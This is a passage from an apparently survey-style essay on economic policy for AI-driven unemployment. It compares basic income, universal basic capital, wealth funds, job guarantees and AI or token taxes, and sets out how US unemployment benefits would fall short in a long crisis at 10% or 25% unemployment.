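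The survey also makes the point that a UBI does little about inequality unless the right people pay for it. If one person has $10,000 and another has $110,000, giving each of them $12,000 leaves the gap at $100,000. If a 20% tax on both pays for it, they end up with $20,000 and $100,000, and the gap shrinks to $80,000. When nearly all income comes from capital, the result is

gap after tax = (1 − τ) × gap before tax

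where τ is the tax rate on capital income and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. A 50% tax halves the gap. A 100% tax removes it, although nobody would then have a financial reason to own or maintain anything.

### Shares instead of cheques

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone an ownership stake in productive assets so they can live on the returns. The payments grow automatically with capital income, so governments don't have to keep voting for increases. UBC is the only policy in the survey that changes who owns the capital rather than who receives the income from it. Other simulations also suggest that redistributing wealth reduces wealth inequality more than redistributing income does. In Wossnig's model, taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a UBI left it almost unchanged.

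Sam Altman proposed a version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares into an American Equity Fund, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult. Altman estimated that within about ten years each adult would get about $13,500 a year. People could spend the money as they liked but could not sell or borrow against future payments. If companies paid entirely in shares for ten years, they would transfer about 22% of their ownership.

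In a 2024 podcast, Altman also suggested what he called universal basic compute. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model, to use, sell or give away. If computing hardware stays scarce, as Growiec and colleagues expect, the share could keep its value, whereas a fixed number of words from a chatbot would lose value as they got cheaper to produce.

UBC's weak point is how much capital it needs at the start. Paying someone $12,000 a year at a 4% return requires a stake worth $300,000. For 270 million adults that comes to $81 trillion, more than the roughly $70 trillion value of the whole American stock market at the end of 2025. If share values rose as much as capital income does in the doubled economy, about a quarter of the market would be enough. UBC is therefore a poor way to support people soon after they lose their jobs but a much better one later,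 provided the public acquired its shares before the boom.

People may also sell their universal basic capital (UBC) holdings. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them almost at once for very little, and a small number of investors ended up controlling much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate UBC holdings. Under the economist Michael Garman's proposal, which follows this logic, large firms would hand part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares".

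In a public wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the returns or spends them on services. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, which is more than $350,000 for each resident, but building it took about three decades and large oil revenues. For countries without oil, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* that companies should give up 1% to 5% of their shares in return for major public research grants, computing power or contracts. At a 4% return, a 3% stake in a trillion-dollar company would pay each American adult about $4.50 a year, so a fund would need hundreds of such stakes, or another source of money, to raise incomes much.

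Their other source of revenue is a tax on the value that AI and robots add, at a rate that rises when a firm replaces workers and falls when it trains them. To collect it, officials would have to divide the value of each piece of work among people, software, robots, data and other equipment. Firms and the tax office could argue about that division for years.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) suggests wealth funds only for fast-moving scenarios with dramatic job losses. It also describes a British proposal, the AI Bond, to invest in the companies and infrastructure behind AI and spread the returns across the country. But public ownership creates a conflict of interest, because a government that pays its citizens out of AI companies' profits has a reason to go easy on those companies when they break the rules.

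### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee is a public offer of paid work to anyone who wants it. The economist Pavlina Tcherneva and Senator Bernie Sanders have supported versions of it in the United States. Kasy and Lehner (2026), in *Welfare for the 21st century*, argue that it resembles a UBI more than people assume. Neither depends on someone's work history, savings or willingness to apply for private jobs, so officials don't need to monitor claimants.

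A job guarantee could be part-time, since British evidence suggests that eight hours of work a week may bring most of the mental health benefit of a job. At $15 an hour, each participant would earn $6,240 a year. If all of the roughly 200 million Americans aged 18 to 64 took part, wages would cost about $1.25 trillion a year, not counting supervisors, tools and buildings. Participants would still need another income to live on, so under near-universal automation the scheme makes more sense as an addition to a UBI than as a replacement for one.

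Finding real work for people would be much harder than paying for it. In the 1930s the government could put people to work on roads and schools because it had no machine that could build them more cheaply. Korinek lists activities in which people may go on preferring other people, including sport, art, religion, personal relationships and overseeing AI. Many of these jobs suit only some people, and a state that paid millions of people to provide companionship might find that nobody wanted it from a stranger employed for the purpose.

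### Which taxes would still raise money

OpenAI wants governments to rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing capital. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that the company proposed higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, as well as a tax on automated labour. Revenue from a capital tax grows as more income goes to owners, but owners can disguise profits or move them abroad. The tax specialist David Gamage therefore suggests adding a low-rate tax on the value of businesses. A company can understate its profits or dispute its valuation, but it is hard to do both at once.

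A land tax is attractive because land cannot move abroad and taxing it does not reduce the supply, but it would not raise enough. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of American income. Taxing away all of that income would raise at most $1.3 trillion a year, or about $400 a month for each adult. The share could rise if land became the main thing that machines could not make.

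Consumption taxes, such as value-added tax (VAT), are easier to collect, and all 38 OECD countries except the United States have a national VAT. Unlike a tax on profits, a consumption tax at a constant rate does not discourage saving and investment. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think such taxes could raise much of the revenue needed during the transition, while people still consume most of what the economy makes.

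A consumption tax would later raise less money if most output went to building more machines. If people consume 70 of every 100 units the economy produces, a 20% tax raises 14 units. If their consumption falls to 20 units, it raises only 4. Consumption taxes also fall hardest on poorer people, who spend a larger share of their income, unless the government returns the money equally, as a UBI would.

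Several Americans proposed taxes on AI use in 2026. The businessman Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge on each token, one of the small pieces of text that AI models process. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, called for a 10% surcharge on token charges, about the rate of employers' payroll tax, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use. Anthropic thinks taxes on tokens and computing hardware deserve serious study, although they would reduce its profits.

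Dave Friedman's reply to Cuban, which Wossnig summarises, weakens the case for a charge per token. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could count fewer without changing the service. Token prices have also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a charge that starts out tiny could soon exceed the price. A tax on revenue avoids both problems, but taxing American providers either way gives customers a reason to switch to foreign ones.

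Even a well-designed tax on AI software might eventually raise little revenue, because in the survey's model software's share of income shrinks towards zero. A 20% tax on software income raises 2% of national income if software earns 10% of it, but only 0.2% if software's share falls to 1%. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour UBC, or a UBI funded by capital taxes that cover the returns on computers and robots.

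A token tax could still reduce inequality more than a general capital tax in the early years, because few people own AI companies. The survey's conclusion depends on competition making software cheap. If one company had the only model good enough to run the robots, it could keep its prices high and collect much of the income. A tax on software would then be worth having for longer.

### Countries that import their AI

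A tax on domestic capital does little for a country whose AI is foreign-owned, because much of the income leaves as licence fees. In Wossnig's simulations, ordinary taxes on profits, robots, computers and tokens mostly missed those fees. Only a levy charged where the service is sold or where the payment leaves the country reached them. Governments could tax the foreign company's local revenue, as Britain's digital services tax does, or withhold part of each licence payment as tax.

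At Wossnig's cautious figure of an eighth of output, fees would come to £375 billion a year in a country with Britain's output of about £3 trillion. Withholding 20% of them would raise £75 billion, or about £110 a month for each adult. This would help but would not replace wages. In the simulations, the fees grow to about a quarter of output if the AI owner's power to set prices rises with automation.

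A levy on licence fees also works only if the government can withstand pressure from the AI owner's country. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Poor countries would have even less to tax. Korinek regards the global distribution of income as the most severe challenge, since a payment to Americans would not help a clerk in Manila whose employer has switched to American software. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults would cost about $70 trillion a year, or roughly 60% of world output in 2025. Growiec and colleagues mention a worldwide UBI, but no institution today could collect the money for one.

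### Slowing automation down

Slowing the spread of automation would give people and governments time to adjust. If about 4% of a firm's bookkeepers retire or leave each year and it hires no replacements, it can halve their number in 17 years without layoffs. If software makes half of them redundant in three years, the firm has to dismiss most of that half. Even slow automation hurts young people who would have applied for those jobs.

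If disruption came faster than the economy could adapt, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives that control how fast firms displace workers. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. An automation tax would also slow displacement, as it does in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, proposes that countries agree to cap their production of robots and computing hardware, auction production permits and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". This would slow automation as well as provide income. Companies would have to buy the permits before building anything, so the scheme would be harder to evade than a tax on profits. But each country would gain by secretly building more, so the agreement would need inspections.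 The cap would also delay the machines' benefits, such as cheaper medicine.

### Welfare, agency and feasibility

Some of these policies would make people better off without giving them any say over the economy. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for both welfare and agency, by which they mean people's democratic power, resilience to shocks and income. They also consider whether each policy would work in different economic scenarios and how feasible it is, stressing that feasibility varies a good deal.

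These tests favour different policies. A UBI does well on welfare, and the United States showed in 2020 and 2021 that it could send money to most of its adults within weeks. It does less well on agency, because it gives recipients no control beyond their votes. UBC gives them property, but a law that takes shares from every large company would face far more opposition than a cash payment. A token tax would be fairly easy to introduce but might raise little once software became cheap. A government that wanted protection in every scenario would probably have to combine a payment it could start quickly with a fund that took decades to grow.

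### Work and capital flight

The usual objection to a guaranteed income is that people would stop working. In the trials they worked slightly less, but a payment large enough to live on might have a bigger effect. Kasy and Lehner argue that when people work less, the loss falls mainly on the government. Someone who was already working about as much as they wanted gains little from cutting their hours, but the government loses tax revenue. If a person who pays 30% tax earns $3,000 less, the government loses $900.

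The objection that a universal basic income (UBI) would discourage work, and so reduce tax revenue, matters most when automation is only partial. Hospitals would still need nurses, and the nurses' taxes would help pay for everyone else's income. Under near-universal automation, the objection would hardly matter because governments would collect little from wages anyway. A UBI introduced early could therefore be harder to fund than one introduced later, even though people would need help in both periods.

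Capital flight is the more serious danger in the long run. Wossnig's model uses research that found about 2% fewer very wealthy residents for each percentage point of wealth tax, which suggests that a modest tax would drive away few people. But those estimates come from taxes of a few percent or less, and a government that relied on capital taxes would need much higher ones. Data centres could also move more easily than people.

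Several proposals are designed to limit capital flight. Garman would base companies' contributions on their domestic sales, and Gamage would tax profits according to where customers live, so that a company could avoid paying only if it stopped selling in that market. Trammell and Ho point out that a public fund or a citizen with shares receives dividends wherever the company moves. Growiec and colleagues still think that international coordination would make both UBI and UBC more effective.

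### Who controls the payments

If most adults lived on a government payment, whoever controlled it would have great power over them, as relief officials did in Marienthal. An unconditional payment reduces that risk because officials do not judge who should receive it. But a government could still change the law, and people without jobs could not strike to oppose the change.

Trammell and Ho arrange the proposals by how much control over capital they give to ordinary people. Charity gives the least, since people can only hope that robot owners remain generous. A UBI gives citizens some control through the governments they elect. A public fund also gives the state votes as a shareholder, and UBC lets citizens cast those votes themselves. For the most control, they imagine giving each person a switch that could shut down some of the machines, to replace workers' former power to stop production.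 They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, and use it mainly to illustrate how far control could go.

One reply to the fear that a monthly payment would make people dependent is that rich countries already support pensioners and disabled people. People who wanted more security than the payment offers could also spend part of it on shares.

But many people might save too little, and small investors often cannot buy into private companies. Widespread ownership may also benefit everyone by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics, but no individual would consider this when deciding whether to buy shares. These are good reasons for a government to give people shares as well as cash. Shares would not protect people completely, since a government that could cancel a UBI might also confiscate property, though it would have to take something people already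 owned.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution offered by AI companies cannot work, because people usually win social contracts by forcing concessions from the powerful. A company could also withdraw its offer if its reasons for making it changed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports considering basic income, wealth funds and shared equity if unemployment becomes unprecedented, but is less certain about the right answers in that case. If people wait for that level of unemployment before demanding a stake in the machines, they will have less bargaining power than they do now, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes.

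## How far does existing policy fall short?

A wealth fund or a universal basic income would take years to set up, so people who lost work to automation would first depend on existing programmes. Governments designed most of these for short spells between jobs. If American unemployment stayed at 10% for five years, most people who found no work would run out of cash benefits within the first year. At 25%, the same rules would leave tens of millions without cash benefits. By early December 2026, no government had enacted a plan for either case.

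### Five years at 10% in the United States

Unemployment Insurance, a joint federal-state program, pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Dynan and colleagues put the usual benefit at about half the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Some states are much less generous. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week and limited benefits to 12 weeks when its unemployment rate was 5% or lower. Washington State's maximum was above $1,000 a week. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a national system with automatic triggers.

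In an ordinary year, fewer than three in ten unemployed Americans receive unemployment insurance. The rest get nothing because they quit, worked for themselves, earned too little, used up their weeks of benefits or never had a job. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that the rules will exclude millions of people whom AI may affect. So far, employers in the occupations most exposed to AI have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than laying people off, and graduates who can't find a first job don't qualify for benefits.

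Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has added 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that the extra weeks can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

In a long crisis, the extra weeks would also stop too early. Under the more generous of the two main triggers, a state's unemployment rate must be at least 6.5% and at least a tenth higher than at the same time in one of the previous two years. If the rate jumps from 4% to 10% and stays there, the state qualifies for two years. In the third year, the rate in both comparison years is 10%, so the current rate would have to reach 11%. The extra weeks therefore end with three years of the crisis still to go. Congress ran into this problem after 2008 and temporarily let states look back three years.

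The trigger for extended unemployment benefits doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. A town where only 40% of adults had jobs but the unemployment rate was back at 5% would get no extension.

Someone laid off early in the crisis would therefore get payments for at most 46 of the 260 weeks. Even the 99 weeks that Congress allowed after 2008 would cover less than two of the five years. In 2010, about 45% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for more than six months. If 10% of today's labour force of about 170 million were unemployed, and the same share had been out of work that long, some 7.5 million people at a time would be past the regular limit.

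After that, a healthy adult without children can get food stamps worth about $300 a month, but only for three months in every three years unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Since 2025, federal law has allowed exceptions to the time limit only in areas where unemployment is above 10%. Cash welfare goes only to poor families with children, usually for no more than five years in a lifetime.

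Many Americans lose their health insurance when they lose a job. Edwards (2026), an economist, thinks this is a bigger obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed than anything in the labour market. People can keep their employer's plan for a while if they pay the employer's share as well as their own. In 2025 the average family plan cost about $2,250 a month, more than the average unemployment benefit of roughly $2,100. Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people, still excludes most childless adults in nine states. From January 2027 most of the other states must require childless adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to qualify, though states can ask to exempt counties with unemployment of 8% or more.

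Five years out of work also weakens a person's later claim to disability and retirement benefits. Federal disability insurance generally covers only people who have worked for about five of the past ten years, so someone who fell ill at the end of the crisis might get nothing. Social Security pensions are based on average earnings over a worker's 35 highest-earning years, and five years without pay can lower that average by up to a seventh.

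### Five years at 25%

At 25% unemployment, about 42 million Americans would be looking for work. Paying each of them the average unemployment benefit, about $480 a week, would cost roughly $1.1 trillion a year, compared with $420 billion at 10% unemployment. The $1.1 trillion is about 4% of national income, or a third of the cost of giving every adult $1,000 a month. The United States could afford it, but payments under current law would be only a fraction of that sum, because most of the 42 million would not qualify for benefits or would have used them up.

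The way states fund unemployment benefits is badly suited to automation. They tax employers' payrolls, and more than 30 states had to borrow from the federal government after 2008. Taxes on employers then rise to repay the loans, which makes workers more expensive just as firms are choosing between people and machines. Anthropic accepts that the federal government could borrow to support incomes through a slump, but says a lasting loss of jobs in a growing economy would need a lasting source of revenue.

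States would also struggle to pay benefits. According to Anthropic, many still run them on old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic, took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Unemployment was above 10% for only a few months of the pandemic. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* stresses that the programme provides temporary and partial support, and asks whether it could cope with millions of lost jobs.

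### Denmark, the Philippines and everyone else

The same five years would look very different in a country with a stronger safety net, and much worse in one with hardly any.

| | United States | Denmark | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Laid-off employees with enough recent pay | People who joined an unemployment fund and worked enough | Laid-off employees with three years of contributions |
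| Payment | About half of past pay, up to a state cap | Up to 90% of past pay, capped at about $3,200 a month | Half of insured pay |
| Usual length | 26 weeks | 2 years | 2 months |
| Share of five years covered | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| Afterwards | Food aid, little cash | Means-tested cash with no time limit | Cash for some poor families with children |

Denmark would keep nearly everyone fed and housed during mass unemployment. Its system combines easy hiring and firing with generous benefits and extensive help finding work, and Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) suggests it as a model for the United States. If a quarter of the Danish labour force drew the maximum benefit, it would cost 6% to 7% of national output before the state taxed some of it back. But Denmark raises about half of its tax revenue from personal incomes, mostly wages, so it could pay for these benefits more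 easily in a long slump than in an economy where wages never recovered. Membership of its unemployment insurance funds is also voluntary, so the system would have trouble if people saw no reason to join.

Much of the office work in the Philippines consists of answering calls and processing documents for foreign firms, so the country could lose jobs to AI while the companies that gain are all foreign-owned. Its unemployment benefit, half pay for two months, is adequate only if workers can find another job quickly.

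Only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection, including pensions and child benefits, according to an International Labour Organization (ILO) estimate cited by Anthropic. The ILO also found that only about one in six unemployed people gets a cash benefit. South Africa has renewed its small monthly payment to poor jobless adults only a year at a time.

### Plans made for an AI shock

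Anthropic's framework is the most detailed plan from an AI company. With unemployment at about 5%, it recommends training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff instead of dismissing them, and investment accounts for every American. At about 10%, it recommends automatic benefit extensions on the same terms in every state. It also recommends monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits and to young people who have searched for some time without finding a first job. The extensions and monthly payments would fill the largest gaps in the American system.

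For unemployment above "historical peaks", Anthropic would extend benefits further and move everyone towards the same basic payment, since it is hard to justify paying people according to what they earned years ago. It lists basic income, wealth funds and new taxes as possibilities, but adds: "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario." It doesn't say which peak it means. American unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982, almost 15% in 2020 and about 25% in 1933. If Anthropic means 1933, its plan has no stage for unemployment stuck at 15% or 20%. The framework also gives no costs.

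Anthropic sells the technology at issue, which is a reason to read its plan carefully. The plan treats some job loss as possibly unavoidable, and Anthropic would lose sales if governments prevented that loss. Anthropic also wants the investment accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to hold shares in AI companies, and Brookings reported in June that Anthropic was preparing for what could be one of the largest share offerings in history. But it supports rules on how fast firms replace workers and says it is willing to pay more tax, neither of which would help its profits. It has committed $350 million of its own money to research trials and a fellowship programme, which is what unemployment benefits for 17 million people would cost every seven hours.

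*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the Brookings economist Robert Litan, sets out a costed plan to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. In 2005, when Americans were worried about office jobs moving abroad, Brainard, Warren and Litan proposed wage insurance, which pays people who have to take a worse-paid job. An American scheme for workers over 50 who lost jobs to trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, so someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 got $5,000 a year.

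Dynan and colleagues report that this wage insurance scheme got people back to work sooner without clearly changing their long-run earnings. Trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. If three million people joined each year and each received $5,000 a year for two years, wage insurance would cost about $30 billion a year, far less than unemployment benefits. But it is cheap partly because it pays nothing to people who find no job, so it would help a smaller share of the unemployed as the crisis got worse.

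Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses does not justify failing to enact policies that would help workers today. Other Equitable Growth work favours combining income support with help finding work. Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026) proposes that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which could also rebuild the unions.

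Nearly all of these plans assume that most displaced people can eventually work again. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* is an exception. It proposes one scheme that would add longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, and another that would guarantee an income if joblessness became widespread and lasting.

### What governments have enacted

When Brookings surveyed American policy in June 2026, it found no plan at any level of government for AI's effect on jobs, and Congress had not passed one by early December. The states have passed narrower laws. Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals in 2025, and several states have followed a 2024 California law that requires human judgment in some sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance. These laws may save particular jobs, but some aim mainly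 to protect patients or consumers, and none provides an income to people who lose their jobs.

The existing policy closest to a scheme for sharing AI's gains is the federal investment account for children, which Congress created in 2025 without AI particularly in mind. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 4% return, that would grow to about $2,000 by the child's eighteenth birthday and then yield about $80 a year.

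Trade Adjustment Assistance would have been a natural starting point for helping people displaced by AI. Equitable Growth (2026) calls it the American policy with the longest history of helping displaced workers. It paid for wage insurance and up to three years of training, but Congress let it lapse, and nobody who has lost a job since June 2022 can join. As a share of its economy, the United States now spends less than a fifth as much on training and job services as the average rich country.

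Most other policy responses to automation are bills and inquiries. New York has a commission on protecting workers' economic security, and its legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers with automation or denying those companies subsidies. Bills in New Jersey would create a right to retraining, and a bill in Congress would make employers disclose layoffs caused by AI. Britain set up a unit in January 2026 to study AI's effect on work and advise ministers.

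According to Osmonbekov (2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*), the most ambitious bill would tax AI tokens and, if AI caused mass unemployment, spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, had called in May for a mass employment programme and complained that the federal government seemed unaware of the danger.

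Public jobs have some support. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 39% preferred guaranteed jobs in a world with little paid work, and 31% preferred a universal payment. But it would be hard to provide enough of them. The Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people in the 1930s, when the labour force was about 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million, a quarter of those out of work if unemployment reached 25%. Dynan and colleagues also doubt that construction could take in many untrained people, because it needs more skill and equipment than it did then, but they think care work could.

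### Crime, families and unrest

Official plans for AI cover income, training and jobs. Neither the American measures nor the British unit has a stated role in preparing for more crime, fewer marriages and births, or unrest.

American programmes do least for the people whose behaviour seems to change most when work disappears. In Brazil, crime after layoffs rose most among young men, and Americans who faced high unemployment in their early twenties ended up with fewer marriages and children. Yet a single man of 22 who has never had a steady job usually gets no unemployment benefits or cash welfare, and he may lose food stamps after three months. In nine states he usually cannot get Medicaid either. Anthropic's payment to young people who cannot find a first job would reach him, although Anthropic proposes it to help pay for food, housing and healthcare.

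Time limits on unemployment benefits create another risk. When a large employer closes, thousands of people start their 26 weeks of benefits at once, so their payments also end at once. Arrests in Brazil jumped when benefits ended, so a town might see a sudden rise in theft six months after a closure. Reducing payments gradually, or ending them at different times for different people, would cost little, but nobody planning for AI has proposed it as a way to prevent crime.

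Budget rules could also make unrest more likely. American states have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so they tend to cut spending when tax revenue falls. Similar cuts preceded unrest in interwar and postwar Europe. States may have to cut grants to cities at the same time, and cities pay for most policing.

### Is it too early to prepare?

Those who favour waiting point out that mass unemployment has not happened. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, by the economist Martha Gimbel, favours improving the general safety net over inventing special schemes. Unemployment Insurance already exists, and officials can pay it without establishing whether AI caused a layoff. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* prefers targeted measures to sweeping ones because the effects will be uneven.

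Past programmes have a better record than Solon and Gramm suggest. They argue that these programmes did little for the people they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else, and that expanding them could idle millions. But Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that training and other help for workers who lost jobs to trade raised their earnings for most of the next decade, though the gains faded. Solon and Gramm have a stronger point about badly designed programmes, since government training has often achieved little unless it was closely tied to employers' needs.

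Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he thinks 10% job displacement within a decade is likely. That is much less alarming than 10% unemployment, because it would mean about 1.6 million lost jobs a year in the United States, where employers already lay off about 20 million people a year. If the same losses came within two years, layoffs would rise by about 40%.

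Acemoglu also signed "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released on 13 July 2026 (reproduced in Fortune, 2026). It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. It urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and start building incentives and guardrails, but endorses no particular policy. The statement is good evidence that many experts take the risk seriously, but not that mass unemployment is likely, because it doesn't predict an unemployment rate.

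Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes more forceful remarks from several of the people behind the statement. Korinek, on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

Policies that take years to build need to be prepared before mass unemployment arrives. In 2020 the US federal government sent cheques to most adults within weeks, but states took months to change their unemployment benefits. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the debate about Chinese imports came only after the damage to factory towns was entrenched. They add that if AI's gains go mainly to a few owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block some policies.

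Waiting makes more sense for a large tax on AI or a full basic income, which would be costly mistakes if few jobs disappeared. There is little reason to delay replacing old payment systems, since better ones would be useful in an ordinary recession. There is also little reason to delay changing the trigger for extended benefits, which compares unemployment with its level in the previous two years and so would end the benefits halfway through a long crisis. Removing that comparison would cost nothing until unemployment was high.

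As a middle course, Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress pass larger measures now that would take effect only if unemployment stayed above a set level or capital's share of income rose above a set level. A third trigger, based on the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54, would account for people who have given up looking for work and so aren't counted as unemployed. That age range would also exclude most students and pensioners.
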